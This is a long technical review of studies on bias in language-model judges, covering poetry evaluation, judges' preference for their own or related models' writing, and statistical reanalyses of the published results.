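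### What the judges of Tang poems missed

Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025), in *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, view model judges much less favorably. They studied imitations of Tang dynasty poetry, which follows strict rules for line length, tone and rhyme. Six fairly small open models wrote the poems: Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Gemma-2-9B, GLM-4-9B, Mistral-7B and Baichuan2-7B. Each prompt combined one of four forms with one each of five poets to imitate, five themes, five emotions and five images, for 2,500 combinations per model and about 15,000 poems in all.

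The same six models then judged all the poems, including their own. They gave each poem a whole-number score from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- prosody (tones, rhyme and rhythm)
- relevance to the theme
- consistency of emotion
- imagery and structure
- authenticity of the classical language

The judges' prompt listed the imitated poet under the heading "Poet" and did not say that a model had written the poem, so a judge could have mistaken an imitation of Li Bai for a poem by Li Bai. This may have raised the scores for all six writers.

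The judges generally scored poems by Qwen, Gemma, GLM and DeepSeek higher than those by Baichuan and Mistral. Ma and colleagues took 50 poems each from Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma, the three models whose poems other models scored highest, and removed the models' names. Two scholars of classical Chinese poetry, one of them an author of the study, scored these 150 poems on the same five qualities.

The scholars clearly preferred Qwen's poems, which averaged 4.53, to those of Gemma (3.76) and DeepSeek (3.72). Gemma's poems did well on theme but averaged only 1.72 for prosody. Gemma often wrote seven-character quatrains when the prompt asked for another form, and it sometimes put English words into Chinese lines. The model judges rated Gemma's poems almost as highly as Qwen's, even though the judges' prompt stated the requested form.

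The next table shows the rank correlations between the scholars' scores and the judges' average scores. An asterisk marks those that are statistically significant.

| Quality | All 150 poems | Qwen | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosody | 0.20* | −0.03 | 0.10 | −0.18 |
| Theme | 0.31* | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.62* |
| Emotion | 0.23* | 0.02 | 0.35* | 0.30* |
| Imagery and structure | 0.10 | −0.16 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
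| Language | 0.30* | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.60* |

None of the correlations between the judges' and the scholars' scores is significant for Qwen, the scholars' favorite. Ma and colleagues conclude that the judges failed to detect what the scholars valued in its poems. But the scholars scored Qwen's poems so highly that their scores had little variation to correlate with the judges'. Their average for imagery and structure was 4.96, so at most two of the 50 poems can have received less than a 5, and the correlation for that quality depends almost entirely on how the judges scored those one or two poems.

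The correlations also don't reliably show whether the judges detected Gemma's faults. A judge that gave every Gemma poem a 2 for prosody would have detected the problem, but its identical scores would not correlate with the scholars'. The high overall scores for Gemma are better evidence that the judges missed its faults or gave them too little weight. The judges may have detected some faults, since their scores for Gemma's language correlated fairly well with the scholars'.

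Ma and colleagues describe the judges as an "echo chamber" that systematically overrates machine poems. Part of their evidence is that the judges' scores, plotted across the six writers, do not form parallel lines. But parallel lines would mean that the judges agreed about the writers and differed only in generosity, so the lack of them suggests that the judges disagreed about the writers. The judges' shared failure to penalize Gemma fits the "echo chamber" description better.

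Even if the judges share a blind spot, that does not show that they prefer machine-written text, because no judge in this experiment scored a human poem. They might have missed the same faults in a clumsy human imitation of Tang verse, in which case they would be poor judges of prosody with no preference for machines.

### How the Tang judges scored their own poems

Every model judged every writer, so the study's design could measure an own-model premium, but the comparisons that Ma and colleagues report do not isolate it. They first compare each model's score for its own poems with the other judges' scores for the same poems. By this measure, Baichuan, GLM and Mistral overrated their own poems, while DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen underrated theirs. But the models that overrated their own poems were also the generous judges, and those that underrated theirs were the strict ones, so the result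 may only reflect how each model scores everyone.

They also compare the scores four judges gave their own poems with the scores those judges gave other poems. This accounts for some judges being more generous overall, but not for some models writing better poems.

| Judge | Own poems | Other models' poems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 4.72 | 4.64 | +0.08 |
| GLM | 4.73 | 4.60 | +0.13 |
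| Baichuan | 4.63 | 4.50 | +0.13 |
| Qwen | 4.06 | 3.86 | +0.20 |

The paper prints the difference between Baichuan's two scores as −0.13, but the scores give +0.13. Qwen scored its own poems lower than other judges did, but higher than it scored other models' poems, so the two comparisons lead to opposite conclusions about it. Both results would be expected if Qwen is a strict judge that writes well.

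Mistral's and Baichuan's scores are more informative because the judges as a group rated these two writers lowest. Without an own-model premium, each should have scored its own poems below the others'. Both scored them slightly higher, by 0.08 and 0.13 points in the table, which suggests a small premium somewhat larger than those differences.

### Ranking human poems

Model judges look much better in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adapted the Consensual Assessment Technique, a method from psychology in which experts independently rate works by unnamed creators, using their own sense of what is creative. The 90 poems, all written by people, came from an earlier study. Thirty had appeared in *Poetry*, a leading magazine, 30 in magazines that pay $5 to $10 per poem, and 30 on an amateur forum, where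 they had received no positive feedback. The researchers used the place of publication as the standard of quality instead of an expert panel.

Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o each received 100 random sets of 15 poems, five from each tier. They scored the poems from 1 to 5, using the whole scale, and ranked them from best to worst. The researchers then averaged each poem's rank over all the sets in which it appeared, about 17 per poem. For quality, the resulting order correlated with the three tiers at 0.87 for Claude and 0.82 for GPT-4o. The correlation for non-expert readers in the earlier study was −0.33, meaning they tended to prefer the amateur poems. Their highest correlation on any criterion was 0.38, for novelty.

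The models may have had help that the technique is meant to rule out. The prompt told them to list each poem by author and title, so they evidently saw the poets' names, and the poems from *Poetry* may have been in their training data. When the models instead assigned single poems to a tier, with a prompt that did not ask for names, the correlations fell to 0.57 for Claude and 0.62 for GPT-4o, still higher than for the non-expert readers. The single-poem test also prevented the models from comparing poems, so the drop does not show how much the names helped.

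Another result suggests that the models based their rankings on one general impression of each poem. Besides quality, they ranked the poems for innovativeness, defined as being unlike other poems they had seen, and for similarity, defined as the opposite. In the published averages, the two models ranked the poems from *Poetry* highest for both innovativeness and similarity.

The success of these judges is compatible with the failures of the Tang judges. Sawicki and colleagues had two of the strongest models of 2024 directly compare poems of very different quality. The Tang judges were much smaller models that scored one poem at a time, and the poems that the scholars checked varied less in quality. Averaging many rankings also removes much of the random error.

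More importantly, as with the stories, a judge that ranks human poems well could still favor machine poems. To test this, researchers could add machine poems to the sets of 15, remove the names, and compare the judges' rankings with those of expert readers.

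## Does a judge prefer its own writing to that of other models?

Some judges prefer their own writing, while others score it more harshly than they should. In the data that allow the fairest comparison, judges show almost no preference on average for their own text over other models' text, although they strongly prefer machine text in general. Most of the evidence comes from product descriptions, factual answers and summaries. Researchers have collected suitable data for fiction but have not yet published a measure of this preference.

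### Models as writers and shoppers

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B as both writers and judges. Each model described 109 products from an online shop, wrote abstracts for 100 scientific papers and summarized the plots of 250 films. All five then chose between each machine text and a human text about the same item, seeing every pair in both orders.

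The researchers asked the judges which product to choose, which paper to include in a literature review and which film to recommend, not which text was better written. Thirteen research assistants made the same kinds of choices for descriptions by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, without knowing who had written the texts. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the machine-written description.

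| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The models favored machine text more than people did in five of the six comparisons, and by a very large margin for products. The human figures are rough because only six human assistants judged each kind of item. The assistants could also answer that they had no preference. In a 2024 draft of the study, *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues counted those answers in the total, which lowered the share for machine text. Without them, the share of people's choices going to GPT-3.5's product descriptions would rise from 29% to 34%, still far below the models' share.

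These percentages are about machine-text preference. They don't show whether GPT-4, for example, likes GPT-4's descriptions more than the other judges do.

### An apparent premium with two writers

The 2024 draft had only two writers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but more judges. Its results show how to calculate an own-model premium and how easily a small table can mislead. The next table shows how often the two writers and the three largest models that only judged chose the machine-written product description.

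| Judge | GPT-3.5's text | GPT-4's text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.16 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose their own text at rates of 0.74 and 0.88, an average of 0.81. They chose each other's text at rates of 0.89 and 0.62, an average of 0.755. The difference, 0.055, is the premium they gave their own text. The same calculation gives 0.06 with a second version of the writing prompt and −0.005 for paper abstracts.

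The premium of 0.055 may not reflect favoritism, because two judges that wrote none of the texts show one nearly as large. If we treat Mixtral as the author of GPT-3.5's texts and Llama as the author of GPT-4's, their "own" texts average 0.84 and each other's 0.795, a premium of 0.045. This premium arises because Llama preferred GPT-4's descriptions to GPT-3.5's by a wider margin than Mixtral did. Judges differ in this way for reasons unrelated to authorship, and with only two writers we cannot distinguish such a difference from favoritism.

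### The average premium among five judges

In the 2025 study, each of five models both wrote and judged, which allows a better test. Żatuchin rebuilt the study's three tables from the counts Laurito and colleagues had put online, which cover 21,828 valid choices, and his results matched every published value. He then subtracted each writer's general appeal and each judge's general leaning, as in the two-way model, to see what remained when a model judged its own writing.

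| Item | Own text | Other models' text | Premium | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | −0.026 to 0.053 | 0.24 |
| Papers | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | −0.046 to 0.027 | 0.74 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | −0.013 to 0.121 | 0.07 |
| All three | – | – | +0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 | 0.14 |

The p-values come from a permutation test in which Żatuchin shuffled which judge counted as "self" for each writer. For products, 29 of the 120 possible matchings gave a premium at least as large as the true matching did, so the result is consistent with chance. Eight matchings did so for films, and 17 did for all three kinds of item combined.

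A cruder check gives a similar impression. In four of the 15 combinations of writer and kind of item, the judge that favored the writer's text most was the writer's own model. Random matching would produce three on average.

The preference the judges shared was much larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The judges chose GPT-3.5's descriptions less often, between 55% and 76% of the time, but every judge still chose them more often than people did. A seller trying to appeal to these models would have gained far more from using GPT-4 than from finding out which model the buyer used.

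### How firm is the null result?

The premium of 0.019 isn't statistically significant, even with more than 20,000 choices. A standard regression that counts individual choices makes it look highly significant, at nearly four times its standard error. But this regression assumes that, apart from the effects in the model, the shares vary only through random sampling, and Żatuchin found that they varied about four times as much as that. A judge can have a particular liking for one writer's style, or an unstable response to it, and collecting more choices from the same pair of models does not average this out.

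For example, in three runs with the same prompts, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries over human ones 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. It gave no clear answer in 22, 94 and 142 of the 500 trials. The premium is an average over several such shares, so a 16-point swing in one of the 20 shares for other models' text would move it by only 0.008. The same swing in one of the five shares for a judge's own text would move it by 0.032, which is more than the estimate for the three datasets.

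Position bias could also have hidden a judge's preference for its own writing. Llama chose its own product descriptions about 20 percentage points less often than the other judges chose them. But position decided 72% of Llama's choices about its own text, compared with 26% of the other judges' choices, and this pulled Llama's share toward one half. When only choices that stayed the same in both orders were counted, Llama favored its descriptions 2 points more than the others did. Mixtral's apparent 12-point preference for its own product descriptions also disappeared when only those choices were counted. Żatuchin could make this comparison for only four of the 15 combinations of writer and item. The average difference across those four was almost the same with and without the choices that position had decided.

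To check how small a premium the test could detect, Żatuchin added artificial premiums to simulated data. With all three kinds of item combined, the test found a premium of 0.05 in 97% of simulations and had an 80% chance of finding one of 0.034. The results are good evidence against an average premium of 0.05 or more among these judges, but they can't rule out one of 0.02 or 0.03.

The film result is less reassuring. Film summaries are the closest of the three to fiction, and they had the largest estimated premium. They also had the weakest test, with only a 42% chance of detecting a true premium of 0.05, and the interval extends up to 0.121. The pooled estimate helps only if the premium is similar for products, papers and films. If judges favor their own text more when it tells a story, the film estimate is the relevant one, and it is too uncertain to answer the question.

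The study has other limits as evidence about creative writing. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the texts are short descriptions that help someone choose an item, not works read for pleasure. Every choice was also between a machine text and a human one. A judge might show no favoritism toward its own texts in those comparisons and still prefer its own story to another model's, especially if it already chooses machine prose so often that an extra preference for its own would barely show.

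Żatuchin declares a commercial interest. He runs Rankfor.AI, a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and its business depends partly on whether models have the same preferences or each favor their own text. The underlying counts are public, so others can check his calculations.

Żatuchin also applied his method to a table by Tan and colleagues (2024) and found a much larger premium, 0.148. In their experiment, four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and the other written by one of the models. Matching each model with its own passages gave the largest premium of the 24 possible matchings. But a passage that a model writes to answer a question tends to contain the answer the model would have given anyway. The models may have relied on their own passages because of this agreement in content, which would explain the result without a preference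 for their own prose.

### When the judge's own answer is worse

Other researchers look for cases in which a judge prefers its own answer to a better one. Such a preference is a mistake, but it isn't necessarily favoritism. A model that got a math problem wrong may be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one, whoever wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a stricter baseline for this reason. They start with a question on which the judge's own answer is wrong, or worse than a rival's, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. They then replace that answer with another model's answer that also lost to the same rival, and have the judge vote again. The probability that it votes for the replacement shows how often the judge makes this kind of mistake when its own work isn't involved. They count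 only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

The researchers reran four earlier studies this way, with 16 models and nine datasets. These examples show how much the baseline can change the results. The middle column is the first figure minus the published difference.

| Judge and task | Vote for own worse answer | Vote for stand-in's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
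| Qwen2.5 72B, competition math | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, competition math | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| GPT-4, short news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B gave about a third of its vote to its own wrong math answers, which an earlier study would have counted as self-preference, but it gave slightly more to other models' wrong answers. In a rerun of the work by Panickssery and colleagues that first linked self-preference to models recognizing their own text, GPT-4 was much more likely to vote for another model's inferior summary than for one of its own.

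Overall, 51% of the cases remained statistically significant. Roytburg and colleagues also report that the baseline removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, but what remains can still be large for an individual model. In competition math, the average reduction was almost 99%, yet Qwen2.5 72B kept a difference of 20 points. That average includes seven models whose difference fell below zero, each counted as a reduction of more than 100%. The estimate for Qwen is uncertain because it got only 20 of the problems wrong.

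More of the effect remained on tasks without a fixed answer. For translation and questions about common misconceptions, the difference was still significant in all six combinations of judge and task, ranging from 3 to 12 points. Fiction is more like these tasks than math. However, the researchers had no human verdicts for these tasks, so they used a majority vote of three other models to decide which answer was worse.

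Two answers matched because both lost may still differ in quality or persuasiveness. A strong model may write wrong answers that sound convincing to every judge, including itself. It would then vote for its own wrong answers more often than for a weaker stand-in's, which would count as self-preference under the baseline but as a writer effect under the two-way model. Researchers could separate self-preference from persuasiveness by having other judges vote on the same pairs. This matters particularly for Qwen2.5 72B, because larger models tended to show larger differences and may also make more persuasive mistakes.

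### Different judges, different premiums

Self-preference can average near zero even when individual judges are biased, because judges that favor their own text can offset those that undervalue it. Yang and colleagues found nearly this pattern among 20 judges, of which eight had a positive self-preference and nine had a negative one.

*Play Favorites* estimates a separate premium for each of nine judges. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and three trained human raters scored every answer on six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. The same nine models then scored all the answers. The statistical model predicts each judge's score roughly as follows:

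judge's score = leniency + slope × human score + own-model premium + family premium

The first term accounts for some judges being more generous than others, and the slope accounts for some responding more strongly to quality. The premium is the extra credit a judge gives its own answer over another model's answer with the same human score.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive premiums. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet had almost none, and Llama 3 8B had a significant negative one, mainly because it marked down its own answers for adding information not in the source. The premiums were small in absolute terms, around 0.02 for the stronger judges. But the average scores were mostly between 0.90 and 1.00, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed in quality by about 0.02, so a premium of that size could determine which of them ranked first.

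These estimates depend on the human scores capturing quality. The three raters' scores were quite noisy, with an agreement coefficient of 0.28 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), partly because most answers got high marks. If GPT-4o's answers had merits that the raters missed, or a style that all model judges like, its premium would be overestimated. The researchers partly tested this by replacing the human scores with scores from model judges in other families. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had positive premiums, so a taste shared by all the judges is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

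The choice of prompts is the more serious limitation for creative writing. The researchers left out requests that seemed too subjective, such as "Tell me a joke". They found higher premiums for open-ended questions than for summaries, but the summarization datasets were also older, so the judges may have seen them in training.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds large differences between judges, in this case on medical answers. It measures how often a judge wrongly credits an answer with meeting a requirement. GPT-5's error rate was 1.54 times as high for its own answers as for other models' answers. For Llama 4 Maverick, the ratio was 0.71, meaning that it was less likely to give undeserved credit to its own answers than to those of other models.

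Measured self-preference depends on the reference used to decide what counts as an error. One GPT judge with 120 billion parameters had a ratio of 1.00, or no self-preference, when the reference was the verdict of a fixed panel. The ratio rose to 1.26 when the reference excluded the judge's own model family. A panel that shares the judge's preferences can make the judge look neutral.

Stronger models may have larger premiums, so the near-zero average for GPT-4 and its contemporaries may no longer hold. In the same medical data, the ratios for three Qwen models rose with size, from 0.96 to 1.06 to 1.12, and GPT-5 had the highest ratio of all ten judges. The pattern isn't consistent, though, since the smallest Gemma model had a higher ratio than the largest. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, another study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges ranked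 it.

The size of the premium also depends on the task. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark with one judge each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the extra credit a judge gave its own model's translations moved the three-judge average by only about 0.01. But in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, one judge favored the text of a related model, the original GPT-4, by 11.0 points more than expected from human verdicts and those of six other judges. The benchmark groups a judge's own model with its relatives, so that figure is not necessarily an own-model premium.

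In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten judges scored selections that they and other models had made, without knowing who had made them. According to Żatuchin's summary, the self-preference disappeared on three of the four qualities once the researchers accounted for how good the selections were and how strict each judge was. A selection carries less of a model's prose style than a story does, so this result can't rule out a self-preference that depends on style.

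### The missing result for literary text

The most suitable literary data come from the experiment on Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had 14 models rewrite the incident in 30 of these styles. The same models then compared each machine version with an English translation of Queneau's and chose the one that better matched the style.

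Each judge therefore assessed its own writing and that of 13 other models, which is the comparison needed to estimate the premium. But the study was about how authorship labels change a verdict, and its main results combine the blind choices of all 196 writer-judge pairs. On average, the judges chose the machine text 54.5% of the time.

That average is so close to an even split that it is compatible with either no own-model premium or a very large one. A model judged its own text in only 14 of the 196 pairs. Even if every model had always chosen its own version, the remaining pairs would need to average only 51% to produce the same overall figure.

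Haverals and Martin have published all the models' responses, so anyone could calculate the premium. The precision would be reasonable. Each pair of writer and judge made about 30 blind comparisons. Żatuchin gives a formula for the standard error of the premium with k models and n choices per pair, where p is the typical share for machine text and s is the extra variation between pairs:

standard error = √[(s² + p(1 − p)/n) / (k − 1)]

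With k = 14, n = 30, p = 0.545 and his estimate of 0.037 for s, the standard error is about 0.027. That would give the experiment roughly an 80% chance of detecting a premium of 7 percentage points. Precision could be lower if judges' tastes vary more for literary styles than for product descriptions.

That would be enough to detect a premium as large as those that remained for some judges in the reruns by Roytburg and colleagues, if most judges shared it. It would not be enough to detect a premium of 2 or 3 points. Adding models would help more than adding texts. Żatuchin calculates that a study of eight models with 200 choices per pair is about as likely to detect a 5-point premium as a study of five models with 3,000 choices per pair.

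Story-writing leaderboards could also provide such data when the competing models also serve as judges. The operators would need to publish each judge's scores for each writer, because a single combined rating hides how each judge scored its own stories. Ideally, they would also publish readers' ratings of the same stories.

So far, the only direct evidence that judges favor their own literary writing is weak. It comes from the poetry studies, in which Gemini, Mistral and Baichuan may each have scored their own poems slightly too high.

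## Does a judge prefer writing from its own model family?

Many judges favor writing from their own model family, though not in every study. In the most careful test so far, which used general chat prompts, a judge's choices shifted about five percentage points toward its own family. Judges can also favor models from other families that were trained on the judge's output. No published study seems to have measured either effect on stories or poems.

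### Why relatives might share a taste

A model family is usually a group of models from one developer that share a name, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. They tend to have similar architectures and to learn from much of the same text. *Play Favorites* suggests that these similarities give them a common "evaluation lens". Their post-training is probably similar too, so they may have imitated the same kinds of example answers and learned from the same raters' standards.

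One model can also inherit preferences directly from another. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts two models as related in this way if one is a fine-tuned version of the other or was trained on text the other wrote. The two models can come from different companies. Vicuna, for example, is a version of Meta's Llama trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so it is related to models from both Meta and OpenAI.

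### Four families judging one another

Awuni and colleagues used two models, one large and one small, from each of four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in all. No judge scored its own output. If the two orders produced conflicting verdicts, each side got half a win.

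The table compares how different judges treated the same family's answers.

| Writer's family | Share of wins, same-family judge | Share of wins, other judges | Lift in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 (5.6 to 11.1) |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.2) |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.3) |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 (0.7 to 6.0) |

The average lift of 6.7 points overstates how far each judge's choices shifted toward its own family. When the Yi judge favors Yi over Gemma, it lowers Gemma's share among the "other judges", which increases Gemma's lift. Suppose every judge shifts its choices by d points toward its own family. Each family's share then rises by d with its own judge and falls by d/3 with each other judge, because only a third of the pairs containing that family compare it with the judge's own. The lift is the difference between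 these changes, 4d/3, so a lift of 6.7 points means that d is about 5.

Position bias, by contrast, lowers the measured family preference, because pairs with conflicting verdicts could not show one. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the lift was 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues do not treat this as a corrected estimate, because judges with stable verdicts, such as Qwen, contribute more of these pairs.

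Differences in answer quality do not seem to explain why judges favor their own model family. In a regression, a judge from the same family raised an answer's odds of winning by 31%, or 35% after controls for the families' overall strength, answer length, similarity of style and type of prompt. The researchers also had three people compare 400 pairs without knowing which models had written the answers, then excluded one person under quality criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, and adding their verdicts to the regression changed the same-family coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382. The coefficient should have fallen if judges favored their own family's answers for being better. But the two people agreed only moderately, so their verdicts are a rough control for quality.

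The size of the lift is less certain than its direction. Without the Qwen judge, the average lift falls to 3.7 points. In a rerun, the four smaller models judged the same answers and showed an average lift of 6.6 points. But each family had only two models in the study, so the small judges may have written those answers themselves. If so, the 6.6 points would partly reflect judges favoring their own answers.

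Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable the first 400 characters of every answer were to each judge. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest (perplexities of about 2 and 4). Adding the difference in log-probability to the regression cut the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The same-family advantage in the odds of winning thus fell from about 35% to 12% but remained statistically significant.

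The drop doesn't prove that judges favor text from their own model family because it is predictable. Shared training could make an answer both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can also change the coefficients for purely mathematical reasons.

### Mixed results from other judges

*Play Favorites* found that GPT and Claude judges favored outputs from their own model families, but it found no such preference in Llama and Mistral judges. Llama also had the smallest lift in the four-family experiment, so the two results are broadly consistent.

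In the medical data of *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. According to the paper, this average cannot separate favoritism toward the family from favoritism toward the judge's own answer, because it includes the judge's ranking of its own answer. However, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. If they had favored only their own answers, including those from the other model in the family should have cut the average roughly in half, to about 0.6. The average was still 1.27, which suggests that judges favored the other model's answers nearly as much as their own.

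One direct check found no preference for the judge's own family. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), a DeepSeek-V3.2 judge scored DeepSeek-R1's outputs 0.128 lower than Gemini 3 Flash did, and other developers' outputs 0.11 to 0.13 lower. The check compared only two judges, on a reasoning task, where style may matter less. The product, paper and film data that Żatuchin re-analyzed also provide little evidence, because a same-vendor effect can be estimated there only from one pair of writers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

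### Models that learned from a judge's writing

Li and colleagues tested whether a judge favors models trained on its own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these "students" against one another on two standard sets of questions.

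The preference leakage score compares two judges and their two students. For each student, it is the win rate given by the related judge minus the average of the two judges' win rates, divided by that average. The final score is the mean for the two students. For example, if each judge picks its own student 60% of the time, the average win rate is 50% and the score is 20%. When the students are evenly matched, half the score is the number of percentage points by which each judge leans toward its own student, which is 10 in this example.

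The GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored 23.6% with the Mistral students and 27.9% with the Qwen students. The Llama and Gemini pair scored 16.4% and 21.9%. But the GPT-4o and Llama pair scored only −0.1% and 1.7%, so a judge does not automatically favor its own student. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar tastes that differ from Gemini's.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers, using the Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini judges.

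| Who wrote the student's training answers? | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering the same prompts | 19.3% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering new prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's family and series | 8.9% |
| A model from the judge's family but a different series | 2.8% |

The judge's influence was almost as strong when one student model was used to train another, but weaker when the models only belonged to the same family. The score of 8.9% corresponds to a preference of about 4.5 points in an even match, close to the 5 points in the four-family experiment. The lower score for a different series may reflect the choice of judges as well as the more distant relationship between the models. That test used the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and weaker judges may give noisier verdicts, which would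 hide a preference.

The preference does not seem to require judges to recognize their students. When asked to identify their own students' answers, judges did about as well as chance or worse. The answers did carry traces of the teachers, since a small classifier trained to tell which of the three teachers a student had learned from was right 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to neutralize their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralizing the formatting cut it to 9.8%. Part of this drop could come from the rewriting itself, since one Qwen model rewrote all the answers and may have made them more alike.

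The preference was stronger on open-ended requests, including writing, than on math. It was also stronger when the student learned by imitating the judge's text, which produced the score of 23.6%, than when it trained on the judge's choices between pairs of answers, which produced 5.2%.

### Comments on stories

The result closest to creative work comes from Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, though it concerns comments on stories rather than the stories themselves. They trained small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to give writers useful comments, then had larger models from the same families choose the better of two comments.

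Like Awuni and colleagues, they compared how different judges treated the same writer. Each figure in the table is the win rate a judge gave a model's comments minus the average win rate from the other two judges, in percentage points.

| Judge | Gemma's comments | Llama's comments | Qwen's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | +3.80 | −5.07 | +1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.15 | +2.63 | +1.52 |
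| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.35 | +2.43 | −2.78 |

Gemma and Llama favored writing from their own families, but Qwen gave its own family's writing lower scores than the other judges did. The average same-family premium is 1.2 points. Two of the five other ways to pair judges with model families give a larger average, so the table does not show that judges generally favor their own family.

The result for Qwen is surprising because the same large Qwen model was also used in the four-family experiment, where Qwen's lift was 7.6 points. The difference may come from the task, since a short list of suggested revisions leaves little room for a distinctive style. The training may also have made the small models write less like their families. Stahl and colleagues call the biases minor and took a majority vote of the three judges to reduce them further.

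### The missing test on fiction

*PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025) comes close to testing for family bias in fiction. Its system used Llama 3.3 70B to write story plots suited to a particular reader, and the main judge was also a Llama model. A Gemma judge repeated one comparison, between the full system and a simpler method that puts the reader's past choices directly into the prompt. The two judges' win rates differed by 5.59 points (90% interval 2.28 to 8.90). Because the interval lay within a 10-point margin set in advance, the paper concludes that family bias was limited. But a Llama model wrote both plots in every pair, so a judge that favored Llama equally in both would show no preference between them. The 10-point margin was also wide enough that a family premium as large as any in the four-family experiment could have fallen within it.

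The designs of other fiction studies don't allow this comparison. In the main measurement of *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), judges saw only stories by the other family. The Llama judge used by Tutone and colleagues saw no stories by Llama models.

Ratings from *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) could provide an estimate of same-family preference, at least for very simple stories. Two OpenAI models and three DeepSeek-R1 models wrote stories in words that a three-year-old would understand. Four of these models and one substitute then rated 700 of the stories, including those by the other models. The ratings were meant to check the stories' quality, but researchers could also use them to compare how judges from each family scored the same writer.

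A judge's preference for its own family's fiction could be small if models from different families write similar stories. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), an automated comparison judged only 9.2% to 16.8% of machine stories to be more similar to a human story than to another machine story. A judge that prefers this shared style would favor machine text from any family. But stories by the same model were especially alike, so each family may still have a distinct enough style for judges to favor.

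### The usual judge is a relative

A judge's preference for its own model family matters in practice because the judge is often related to the model being tested. Stahl and colleagues used larger versions of the models they had trained as judges. Ueda and Takayanagi chose a Llama judge for a Llama writer because that judge matched readers' preferences better than the alternatives. Li and colleagues found that researchers commonly use the most advanced models, such as GPT-4, both to write training data and to evaluate the results.

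Even a judge's modest preference for its own family can change a ranking. The 6.7-point lift is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbors in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard scored by a model judge, where the median gap was 1.09 points. The lift and the leaderboard's win rates measure different things, so this compares only their size. Awuni and colleagues also found that 18.5% of verdicts changed when they replaced a panel of judges from all four families with a panel that included a relative of only one of the two writers. Some of those changes probably came from other differences between the judges, such as position bias.

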